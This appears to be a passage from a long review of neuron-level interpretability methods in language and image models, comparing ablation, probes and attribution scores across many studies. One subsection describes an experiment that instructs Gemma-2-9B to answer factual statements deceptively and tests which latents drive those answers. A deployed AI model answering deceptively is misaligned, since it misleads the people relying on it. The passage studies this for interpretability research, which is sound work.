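Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) later compared the rankings directly on the same grammatical task in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They examined Pythia-1B, which has 131,072 MLP neurons, and scored neurons on 400 pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", using RelP and an eight-step version of IG-activations.

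The two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons. Integrated gradients doesn't hold any part of the model constant, so the top neurons are unlikely to rank highly only because of RelP's simplifications. On one graphics processor, scoring all the neurons at one token took about 40 seconds with RelP and two minutes with integrated gradients. However, Pythia's MLP layers aren't gated, so the comparison didn't test the half rule.

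Yao and colleagues normally blocked the gradient from passing through other MLP layers, so that a neuron got credit only for effects that didn't depend on those layers. When they removed the block, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed in that group, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. Changing the baseline from the counterfactual activation to zero had far less effect. The top 50 neurons kept the same order, and 944 of the top 1,024 stayed in that group.

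They then built a circuit from the top RelP neurons and a few found with another method, and dropped three that made little difference. The result had 18 neurons and one attention head. Replacing their activations with their means removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with their activations on the counterfactual sentence moved the preference 83% of the way to its value on that sentence. All 18 neurons were in the top 35 of both rankings, so a researcher who inspected only the top 35 in either would have seen every neuron in the circuit.

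How long a shortlist should be also depends on the model's training. Yao and colleagues estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons at the subject it takes to account for half of the behaviour. Early in training, when Pythia-1B had just learned agreement, the number was 555. By the end it was 31, although the model's accuracy had fallen only from 99.0% to 94.8%. A few dozen neurons may therefore be enough for a behaviour in one model but not in another that performs about as well.

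### Neurons that recur across examples

Agreement sentences are all very similar, and results are less clear for tasks with more varied inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with two to four billion weights. The researchers selected the top 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples per task, then defined the task's circuit as the neurons selected in at least half of the examples.

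Very few neurons recurred that often. With RelP, the task's circuit typically contained only 4.5% of the neurons selected for a single example, and with a version of integrated gradients it contained 3.9%. In a model with 229,376 neurons, about 22,900 would be selected for one example, and only about 1,000 of those would also be in the task's circuit. Almost no neurons appeared in at least 85% of the examples.

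Setting the few recurring neurons to zero still generally reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of random neurons. To measure how specific a circuit was to its task, the researchers took the drop in the task's accuracy from removing that circuit and subtracted the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits. The difference was 26.8 percentage points with RelP and 29.4 with integrated gradients. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, it was only 5.4 and 0.7 points, because the circuits for different tasks shared most of their components.

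The one clear exception was a task in which the model has to work out who receives an object in a sentence. Removing the neuron circuit left accuracy on this task unchanged. High attribution scores are therefore not enough to show that neurons matter, even when the same neurons recur across examples.

The two methods also chose different neurons. The number of neurons in both circuits, divided by the number in either, was only 0.16 on average. For the top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B, the same measure is 44/56, or 0.79. Much of this difference may come from the length of the lists. In Pythia-1B, just removing the gradient block reduced the overlap to 0.21 for the top 1,024 neurons, and the six-task study started from the top 10%, which is many thousands of neurons. The tasks and the versions of integrated gradients also differed, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the results are good reason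 to trust the first few dozen neurons more than the next thousand.

### Selecting neurons for legal reasoning

Onami and colleagues used the simplest score, gradient times activation, to look for neurons involved in legal reasoning. They presented it as a one-step approximation to conductance, which takes too many passes when a model has billions of weights. Their metric was the probability of the correct answer. They tested seven models on Chinese, US and Swiss legal questions, and on mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation.

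For each task, they averaged the scores over a training set, set the top 0.5% of units to zero, and measured accuracy on separate questions. In most cases accuracy fell almost to zero. Removing the top 100 units or fewer had little effect, and the clear decline came as the number removed rose from roughly 100 to 1,000.

Many of these units weren't specific to law. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 selected units were on the lists for all seven tasks, and removing the units on one task's list usually ruined performance on the other tasks too. When Onami and colleagues took the shared units off the lists, removing a task's remaining units mainly affected that task. In their study of state capitals, Arora and colleagues similarly had to exclude by hand 12 neurons that were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. Taking units shared with unrelated tasks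 off a shortlist improves it and takes little compute, since it needs only scores and no further ablations.

The accuracy results are hard to interpret. Onami and colleagues state that removing random units left performance almost the same, but their table contains large changes. In the Llama model, random removal raised accuracy on the Chinese questions from 25.0% to 46.4% and lowered it on the Swiss ones from 35.0% to 9.8%. One intact Gemma model answered only 0.76% of the two-choice common-sense questions correctly, when guessing would get about half right, probably because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. A score of zero after ablation could likewise mean that the model stopped producing readable answers, not that it lost its knowledge of the law.

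The study also shows how much a shortlist depends on the choice of score. Onami and colleagues included units inside the attention layers, and in the Llama model many of the highest-scoring units were in the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights. RelP holds those weights constant, so it would give all of these units a score of zero.

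## Where the three methods disagree about the same neurons

When two methods disagree about a neuron in a large network, it is hard to tell which is right, because nobody knows in advance what the neuron does. It helps to start with a network small enough to understand completely.

### A network with three hidden neurons

Suppose a network has one input, x, and three hidden neurons, a, b and c, that each output x. The network's output is min(a + b, 1). Neuron c has no connection to the output. The input goes from 0 to 1.

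At x = 1, every neuron outputs 1, and so does the network. Setting a to zero leaves the output at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, so a has an ablation score of zero. Neurons b and c also score zero. But setting a and b to zero together lowers the output from 1 to 0.

A probe that predicts x can use any of the three neurons, because their activations are identical. If the probe can use only one neuron and ties are broken at random, it will use the idle neuron c a third of the time. Training the probe to predict the network's output instead of x wouldn't help, because c would still be as informative as a and b.

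With x = 0 as the baseline, conductance splits the credit for the rise in output equally between a and b, giving each 1/2. Neuron c gets 0 because the gradient with respect to it is always zero. The Shapley values are the same.

Each answer depends on an assumption:

- Ablation assumes that the other neurons stay in place. Neuron a scores zero only because b is still there.
- Probing assumes that the network uses the information a separate classifier can find in its neurons. This is false for c.
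- Conductance assumes that the rise from the chosen baseline is the thing to explain. With x = 0.5 as the baseline, the output is 1 all along the path, and all three neurons score zero.

Ablation also depends on a reference point. If x is 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half, a and b each have a mean of 0.5. When x = 1, setting both neurons to their means leaves the output at 1, so even removing the pair seems to do no damage.

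The size of the disagreement varies with the input. The table gives the scores for neuron a when the replacement value and the baseline are both zero. Neuron b has the same scores.

| Input x | Output | Damage from removing a | Damage from removing a and b | Conductance of a | Gradient times activation of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
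| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three scores for a agree at x = 0.4, before the output reaches its limit, but differ once it does. At x = 1, only conductance distinguishes a, which helps produce the output, from c, which doesn't.

Dhamdhere and colleagues made a similar objection to explaining a network with a separately trained linear model. If hidden neurons are correlated, their weights in the linear model may not match their weights in the original network. They also acknowledged that their own approach, which relies on the network's own units, may give less intuitive explanations than starting from a concept chosen by a person.

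### Probes and ablation in image classifiers

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They removed units in groups, so a redundant unit was less likely to hide the effect of removing another.

For each class, such as the junco (a small bird), they sorted the units in a layer by two measures. Selectivity was the difference between a unit's average activation on the class and its average on other classes. Magnitude was its average activation on all images. They split each layer into four bands by selectivity and each band into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

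To test each group, they then trained a probe to recognise the class from that group's units alone. They also set those units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of labels.

The most accurate probes used units from both ends of the selectivity scale, those much more active for the class and those much less active for it. Most of the ablation damage came from removing the units that were both the most selective for the class and the most active. In one AlexNet layer, removing these units dropped the correct label nearly 300 places in the ranking for bookcases. For juncos, the label never dropped more than 60 places. Removing the units that preferred other classes did not affect recognition of the class, although probes on those units were accurate.

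The design of the test may explain this last result. If a unit is active for everything except juncos, a probe can identify a junco from the unit's inactivity. But Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on images of the class itself, and on pictures of juncos the unit's activation is already low, so setting it to zero changes little. Replacing that activation with one from a picture of another class would have been a stronger test.

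Magnitude may also matter partly because of the replacement value, since setting a highly active unit to zero can do damage even if the unit carries little information. Mean ablation would help separate these explanations.

The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, ablating the most selective and active group still did the most damage, but other groups mattered too. The evidence is also thinner outside AlexNet, since Hayne and colleagues tested 50 classes on AlexNet and only eight on the other networks. They suggest that linear probes are somewhat useful because the neurons that probes identify partly overlap with those that affect the output. If so, a shortlist made with a probe would include some neurons that affect the output and many that don't.

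### Information that survives an ablation

Probes and ablation can also disagree when an ablation leaves another copy of the information in the network. Jiang (2026) tested this in *Refit the Probe*, using models that track a changing quantity, such as how deeply brackets are nested at each point in a sequence. The study removed directions instead of individual neurons.

Jiang trained a probe on a layer, removed the direction the probe used, and measured how well the model still did the task, which is a common test of whether a model depends on what a probe found. A new probe trained on the altered activations was about as accurate as the original in every case checked. On the bracket task, removing the direction cut the model's accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could still find the nesting depth.

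To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang kept training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe did better than chance. This lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. Removing only a single direction can be misleading. When a pretrained Mamba model (a sequence model without attention) had to track whether a count was odd or even, removing one direction lowered its accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing the larger set destroyed almost all of its ability to do the task.

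Jiang correctly concludes that neither a large nor a small drop from removing a single direction shows whether the model needed the information. A large drop still helps in drawing up a shortlist, because it shows that the model relied on the part removed. In the three-neuron network, removing a and b destroys the output, so they are the right neurons to inspect even though a probe on c can still predict x perfectly.

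### Removing neurons from a probe instead of the network

In Blicharz and Grunwald's study of AI-written text, removing the probe-selected neurons barely changed detection accuracy for five of the six AI systems. This only looks like the same kind of disagreement, because the accuracy measured was a second probe's, not BERT's. Nobody had trained this version of BERT to detect AI-written text, so it had no output of its own for the task.

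Blicharz and Grunwald removed the neurons from the second probe's inputs but didn't run BERT without them, so the removal couldn't affect BERT's later layers. Their result therefore compares only two probes. The second worked almost as well as the first, which is unsurprising because it lacked only 53 to 92 of the 9,216 inputs.

Text from Cohere's Command model was the exception. Removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald suggest that the information for detecting this model is partly concentrated in a few neurons. Alternatively, its text may have been harder to classify. The second probe was only 90.5% accurate on it, the lowest of the six, so more texts were probably close to the threshold, where a small change reverses the answer.

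Blicharz and Grunwald also tried the reverse of a removal by copying the selected neurons' values from AI-written texts into the data for human-written texts of the same kind, such as news or reviews. The second probe changed its answer on 1.07% to 8.15% of texts, depending on the AI system, which was 10 to 16 times as often as with random neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald describe the effect as causal, which is true of the probe's answer, but the experiment can't show whether BERT uses these neurons for anything.

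### Three scores for the same units

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a probe, a gradient score and ablation on the same units and measured the model's own output. The units were sparse autoencoder latents, so the results may not carry over to neurons. They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Google, and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False".

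The probe ranking ordered the latents by how closely each one's direction matched that of a probe for truth. The gradient ranking ordered them by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The top 100 latents in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Two random lists of 100 would share 0.61 on average, so the rankings were related, but they would have produced very different shortlists.

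Ablating latents on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many latents Tiwari and colleagues removed. Ablating equally large sets of latents that were only on the probe's list changed about 6% of answers, and ablating random sets changed 1%. The difference between the two lists was smaller when they ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The rates were then 12.2% for latents on both lists, 8.5% for those only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. The probe's list was therefore much better than chance at finding latents that affect the output.

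Part of the disagreement arose because Tiwari and colleagues' original probe ranking ignored how active each latent was. Even a latent whose direction matches the probe exactly contributes nothing when it is inactive. When they used a method that accounted for activation to choose 16 latents from the probe, removing those latents changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the original top 16. A probe may therefore perform poorly because of how the researcher turned its weights into a ranking.

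### Conductance and ablation

The 2018 preprint of the conductance paper compares conductance directly with ablation. For each of 100 ImageNet images, Dhamdhere and colleagues found the ten filters with the highest conductance. They removed each filter by itself and recorded how far the score of the network's top label fell. To remove a filter, they set the constant term in its weighted sum to minus infinity, which makes a ReLU filter output zero everywhere.

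In a second experiment, Dhamdhere and colleagues used 100 sentences and the sentiment classifier from their study of negation. They computed how conductance and three other scores each correlated with the damage from ablation. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that the damage rises in an exact straight line with the score and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Score | Image network | Sentiment network |
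|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation agreed with ablation better than conductance did in both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues considered this an artefact of removing filters one at a time, which they compared to computing a "discrete gradient". Gradient times activation estimates the effect of such a removal in one step, so the two scores should match closely. Both also keep the layer's other filters at their normal values for the image. Conductance uses gradients from a series of dimmer versions of the image, which change the other filters' activations too. It can therefore differ from the ablation score even when it correctly divides the output among the filters.

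In the last row of the three-neuron table, at x = 1, removing a does no damage and its gradient times activation is also zero, but its conductance is 0.5. Conductance would better predict the damage from removing a and b together, because its scores for the two neurons add up to the full damage of 1.

Gradient times activation predicted single ablations more accurately in both networks, and it needs only one backward pass. If that prediction is the aim, calling the agreement an artefact goes too far. But Dhamdhere and colleagues are right that this test can't show that gradient times activation better measures a filter's share of the output. Conductance is more useful when the output has saturated or when several neurons do the same job.

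The correlations for activation are low because a ReLU filter's activation is never negative, even when the filter lowers the output. In the sentiment network, the ablation scores for most sentences were a mixture of large positive and negative values, which activation couldn't match. Dhamdhere and colleagues explained that internal influence had a negative correlation because it leaves out terms that conductance includes, one of which was mostly negative in this network.

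The image results may not be a fair comparison of the four scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues seem to have chosen the top ten filters separately for each score. If so, each correlation covers different filters. A correlation among ten high-ranking filters also gives little evidence of whether the score missed an important one among the network's 5,484.

The conductance preprint also reports how many high-conductance filters had to be removed before the network changed its predicted label. The average was 3.7, the maximum was 16, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. By contrast, removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only five images. This is good evidence that conductance finds filters that matter to the network. But the preprint gives no such count for random filters or for gradient times activation, the strongest competitor. A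 change of label can also be minor, such as from one breed of dog to a similar one.

The conference version of Dhamdhere and colleagues' paper omits the ablation tests from its main text. Its abstract instead mentions the feature selection study, in which conductance ranked first. Someone who reads only this version would not learn that a simpler score agreed better with ablation than conductance did.

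Attribution can also predict a neuron's effect on other neurons. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a form of integrated gradients to score how much each neuron in an image network contributes to a neuron in the next layer. They removed the earlier neuron and counted how many of the later neuron's most activating image patches changed. They report a strong correlation between this count and the size of the attribution score. This suggests that attribution and ablation can agree on what a neuron responds to as well as on the output, though it doesn't show that either neuron affects the final label.

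### Disagreements caused by the measurements

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, made a broader comparison in small image classifiers. They trained the same type of network on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. For each network, they mapped the neurons, placing those with similar activations close together, and coloured the map by how active each neuron was, how selective it was, and how removing it affected accuracy on each class.

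The three colourings highlighted different groups of neurons. The neurons most selective for a class weren't necessarily the most active on it, and neither selectivity nor activity fully predicted the effect of removing a neuron. Removing some neurons improved accuracy on one class of clothing. Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single measure is enough to describe what a neuron does. They added that removing one neuron can't show whether it matters by itself or as part of a longer path through the network.

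Their conclusion is plausible, but the maps are weak evidence for it. They compared the colourings mainly by eye. They also measured activation on a single example of each class but ablation damage on all the test images of that class, so two maps could differ even if activation predicted damage well on each image. Removing 10% of a layer changed accuracy only marginally, so the effects of removing single neurons were probably small, and differences between them could easily be noise.

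Scores from the same method can disagree just as much when researchers measure a different part of the output. Mishra scored each attention head by how much removing it raised the loss, once on the model's final answer and once on the reasoning written before it. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.347 in the four models tested. A model has usually stated its final answer in the reasoning already, so it can copy the answer almost perfectly whichever head is removed.

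Mishra used each set of scores to decide which heads to delete. In the two models with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 points lower when the scores were based on final answers than when they were based on reasoning. Results for the two larger models were inconclusive. A researcher should check that a probe, an ablation and an attribution score all used the same inputs and the same measure of the output before treating a disagreement between them as evidence about the methods.

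### Typical errors of each method

The table compares the three methods as ways to find the neurons behind a particular behaviour. A false positive is a neuron that scores highly but has no specific part in the behaviour. A false negative is a neuron that helps produce the behaviour but gets a low score. The compute figures are for scoring every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 prompts.

| | Ablation, one neuron at a time | Transfer learning with a sparse probe | Conductance |
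|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How much worse does the network do without this neuron? | Which neurons are enough to predict this property? | How much of the change in output passed through this neuron? |
| What it needs | Test inputs, a metric and a replacement value | Labelled examples and a penalty or a limit on the number of neurons | Gradients, a baseline input and an output to explain |
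| Cost | About 459 million forward passes | 1,000 forward passes, plus labelling and fitting the probe | 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes with 50 steps |
| Typical false positives | Neurons that every task needs; nearly constant neurons set to zero | Neurons with information that the network doesn't use; neurons that reflect quirks of the examples | Neurons active only on blended inputs; neurons that every task needs |
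| Typical false negatives | Redundant neurons; neurons whose loss later layers offset; effects smaller than the measurement error | Neurons that duplicate ones already selected; neurons that affect the output without predicting the labelled property | Neurons whose activation stays the same along the path; neurons whose positive and negative effects along the path cancel |

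## From a shortlist of neurons to a reading of them

Ablation, probing and attribution tend to miss different neurons, so it makes sense to find candidate neurons with a fast method and check them with a slower one. Shilov and colleagues did this on a very large scale in Llama-3.1-8B, using an attribution score to find candidates and ablation to test them.

Most of the studies described so far began with a task, such as verb agreement or legal questions, and looked for the neurons behind it. Shilov and colleagues instead ran the model on ten million varied prompts, looked for neurons that repeatedly scored highly together, and only then asked what those neurons did.

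### Grouping neurons that score highly together

Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. Shilov and colleagues added about 500,000 prompts of particular kinds, such as computer code and quiz questions. For each prompt, they scored the neurons at the last token, where the model predicts the next one:

score = |activation × gradient of log p|

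Here p is the probability the model gives to its top prediction. The score is the absolute value of gradient times activation, so neurons that lower p can score as highly as neurons that raise it. Computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass per prompt, so ten million prompts were manageable.

They turned the scores into groups of neurons in four steps:

1. For each prompt, keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 in total. (In the last two layers, importance seemed to be spread over more neurons.)
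2. For each pair of neurons, count the prompts that have both on their lists, and link the pair if the count is much higher than chance would produce.
3. Use a standard algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with unusually strong links to one another. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and pool the results.
4. Keep the communities with no more than 128 neurons.

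Raw counts would mislead in step 2, because neurons that are on many lists often appear together by chance. Two unrelated neurons that are each on the lists for 30% of ten million prompts will share about 900,000 prompts, compared with about 1,000 if each is on 1% of the lists. Shilov and colleagues therefore used a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count is above its expected value, and required a z-score of at least 8. For the pair at 1%, one standard deviation is about 32 prompts, so the two neurons would need to share roughly 1,250.

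To check that the score finds the right neurons, Shilov and colleagues used an earlier study by Feucht and colleagues, who had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that perform addition. The model uses many of the same neurons for questions about hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in that layer by their average score on 256 prompts of each type. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays.

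A random list of 40 would contain fewer than one of the 28 addition neurons, so the score is far better than chance, though it still missed 11 of them. Some of those 11 may matter less than the others, because the 28 are not a known right answer. Feucht and colleagues chose them with another selection method, based on how well their output weights matched a direction learned for the task.

### Testing the groups on new prompts

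Shilov and colleagues then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They set neurons to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. A community had to pass three tests, either in all of its layers or in a chosen subset of them.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community's neurons | At least 0.7 |
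| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community's and the "always on" ones | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the "always on" ones | At least 0.7 |

If the model was certain of its prediction, a divergence of 0.7 means the prediction's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means it fell to about 82%. The third test is needed because the model can make some predictions without those layers. For those predictions, any group of neurons would seem sufficient, since removing the rest of the layer does no harm. The "always on" neurons are 17 neurons that were on the lists for more than 20% of prompts.

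Thousands of communities passed the test on at least some prompts. One community of nine neurons controls whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". When Shilov and colleagues removed it, the model continued "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is". Another community, of eight neurons, does addition and subtraction. Given a text about 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model gave the remainder as three, but without the community its top answer was four. A third community has only two neurons, which lower the probability of "fraction" and related words. Removing them raised the probability of "fractions" in one sentence from 0.21 to 0.74.

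For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure fell to 8.7% when a single community had to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, the figure for at least one layer was 6.7%.

These percentages are easy to overinterpret. A prompt counts as explained if a few neurons can stand in for the rest of one MLP layer, while the attention layers and the other 31 MLP layers keep working. Each prompt also has many chances to count as explained, because Shilov and colleagues tried many communities and combinations of layers. When they shuffled neurons between communities, about 3% of prompts still counted as explained.

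The other 90% of prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons, but the method could also have missed smaller sets. The method looks only at the last token, so in "2+5=" it can't connect neurons that read the 2 and the 5 with neurons that add them. Each run of the grouping algorithm also puts a neuron in only one community, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms.

Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort 5,281 of the communities by the kind of behaviour they cover. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 42.3% of these communities and 31.3% of the prompts they explained. Grammar made up 2.9% of communities but 15.3% of prompts. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, recalling facts and copying names from earlier in the text, made up 2.9% of prompts.

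These 5,281 communities came from a single setting of the algorithm, which explained 5.7% of all the new prompts, so retrieval and computation covered less than 0.2%. The model may still have small groups of neurons for these tasks, because few words in ordinary web text require a calculation or an obscure fact. But a researcher who wants to know why a model gave a particular factual answer probably won't find the explanation in this collection, and would do better to score neurons on prompts about that fact.

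### Comparing eight scores

In a separate experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues repeated the whole process with eight scores. The table shows, for each score, the share of about 852,000 prompts explained by the 10,000 most useful communities.

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.04% |
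| Activation × gradient of the token that really came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Communities from the first row, shuffled | 2.91% |

Scores that ignore the gradient did no better than shuffled communities. This is good evidence against choosing neurons by how strongly they respond, since a neuron can be very active without affecting the next word. Multiplying the gradient by the activation also helped, which fits the earlier point that a neuron can have a large gradient and still contribute nothing to a particular output.

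The shuffled communities are a stricter control than random neurons because Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons only within a layer, and every neuron came from a community that had explained at least one prompt. The gap between 2.91% and 9.94% therefore shows the benefit of grouping the right neurons together, beyond the benefit of picking neurons that are often important.

The tests somewhat favour the winner, gradient times activation, because it estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, which is what the tests do. Shilov and colleagues didn't include conductance, integrated gradients or RelP, so we can't tell from their comparison whether any of these would have found more.

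### Six neurons for "an"

The best-studied community is the six "an" neurons mentioned earlier, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. To test how widely the model relies on them, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on those prompts.

Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for instance, the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Exceptions included stock expressions such as "to give you an", where the model could predict "example" without the six neurons. Removing six random neurons, by contrast, had almost no effect on most prompts. Keeping the six neurons and four "always on" neurons, and removing the other 86,006 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

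They then tested how the six neurons work together. Using 100 prompts on which the community had passed, they removed all the other neurons in the six layers except the "always on" ones, and tried each of the 64 possible subsets of the six. The table shows some of the results, with each neuron identified by its layer.

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
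| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest, since it restores most of the prediction without the other five. Yet removing it from the full group barely changes the prediction. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", because the neurons push in the same direction and the prediction holds as long as enough of them remain. The group resembles the two-of-three network, except that its neurons contribute unequal amounts.

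Single ablations would give all six neurons scores close to zero, even the strongest. Gradient times activation estimates the effects of those same ablations, yet the researchers found the six using it. One likely reason is that they kept the top five neurons in each layer, however low their scores. A redundant neuron with a small effect could make the list if nearly all the other neurons in its layer had even smaller effects. The researchers then grouped neurons that often appeared together, which showed that the six belonged with one another.

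Not every community is redundant. One group of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text, such as a filename in a passage about malware. Removing just one of these neurons, in layer 23, raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of the right word, a divergence that large would mean that the word's probability had fallen to about 0.06%.

This is consistent with Mishra's finding that most single neurons in an intact model have effects too small to measure. The copying neuron is far from typical, and Shilov and colleagues measured its effect on one word that depends on it. They had already removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in its community's layers, any of which might have made up for its loss. The figure of 7.37 shows that the other six members of the group can't replace this neuron, but removing it from the intact model could do much less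 damage.

The same caution applies to the "an" neurons. The experiment shows that the six neurons can substitute for one another when the other neurons in those six layers are removed. It doesn't show what removing one of them would do in the intact model, where other neurons may also be able to substitute for it.

### Neurons that are always on

Shilov and colleagues left the 17 "always on" neurons out of the communities but kept them running in the sufficiency and layer-necessity tests. This is a practical way to handle neurons that many predictions depend on, because the damage from removing them could have hidden that a small community was enough for the specific behaviour.

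For "an", the layer-necessity test also shows that the four "always on" neurons can do little by themselves. When they were the only MLP neurons left in the six layers, the median divergence was 3.15, so the six community neurons supply something that these four don't.

Such neurons belong in a full account of the behaviour even if a researcher leaves them off a shortlist, because the six neurons reproduced the prediction only with the other four in place. The 20% cut-off is also arbitrary. A neuron on the lists for 19% of prompts counts as ordinary, although it probably has more to do with the model's general operation than with any single behaviour.

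### Whether neurons have one meaning

After shortlisting a neuron, the researcher has to work out what it does, which is difficult if the neuron is polysemantic. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into smaller units, gives three examples from one layer of a small Gemma model. One neuron responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. They scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 on an automated test of how well a description fits each neuron. The third neuron scored very well despite its mixed inputs, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has one meaning.

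In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons have one main job. He works at Goodfire, the company where Shilov and colleagues did their research. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activations. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and around 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

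Cammarata explains apparently unrelated responses by saying that a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then branches out. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

He also reinterprets a famous neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he now thinks it detects V shapes, because it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The flames are the most convincing evidence, because with enough effort someone can usually find a phrase that covers two unrelated things after the fact, but a description that correctly predicts a third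 is much less likely to be a coincidence.

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with the threshold below which he ignores activations, and with whether he counts two closely related idioms as one thing or two. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose.

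In a 2023 OpenAI project, Cammarata and his colleagues judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. The commentator thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't directly comparable with the 90% because it was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with newer tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer because the model is the same, although the standard for calling a neuron interpretable may have changed along with the tools.

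Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier components activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct functions. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

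This partly answers the problem of polysemantic neurons, because a neuron's weak responses to many things may not affect the output. It's a reason to interpret a shortlisted neuron mainly from its strong activations. But a particular answer can depend on a weak activation, as Choi and colleagues found, so the researcher should check how active the neuron was on that prompt. Although average loss rose by only 2.9%, loss on a few kinds of text could have risen much more.

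### Errors in automated descriptions

A description of a neuron can fail to predict which text activates the neuron, or it can predict this correctly and still be wrong about what the neuron does to the output. Shilov and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues documented both kinds of error in machine-written descriptions in 2023.

The second kind can make a relevant neuron look irrelevant. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both when the text calls for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it calls for the Gospel writer. Choi and colleagues' automated description covers only when the neuron activates and omits John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, because passages about passwords have little in common with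 passages about the Bible, but it has the same effect on the output in both.

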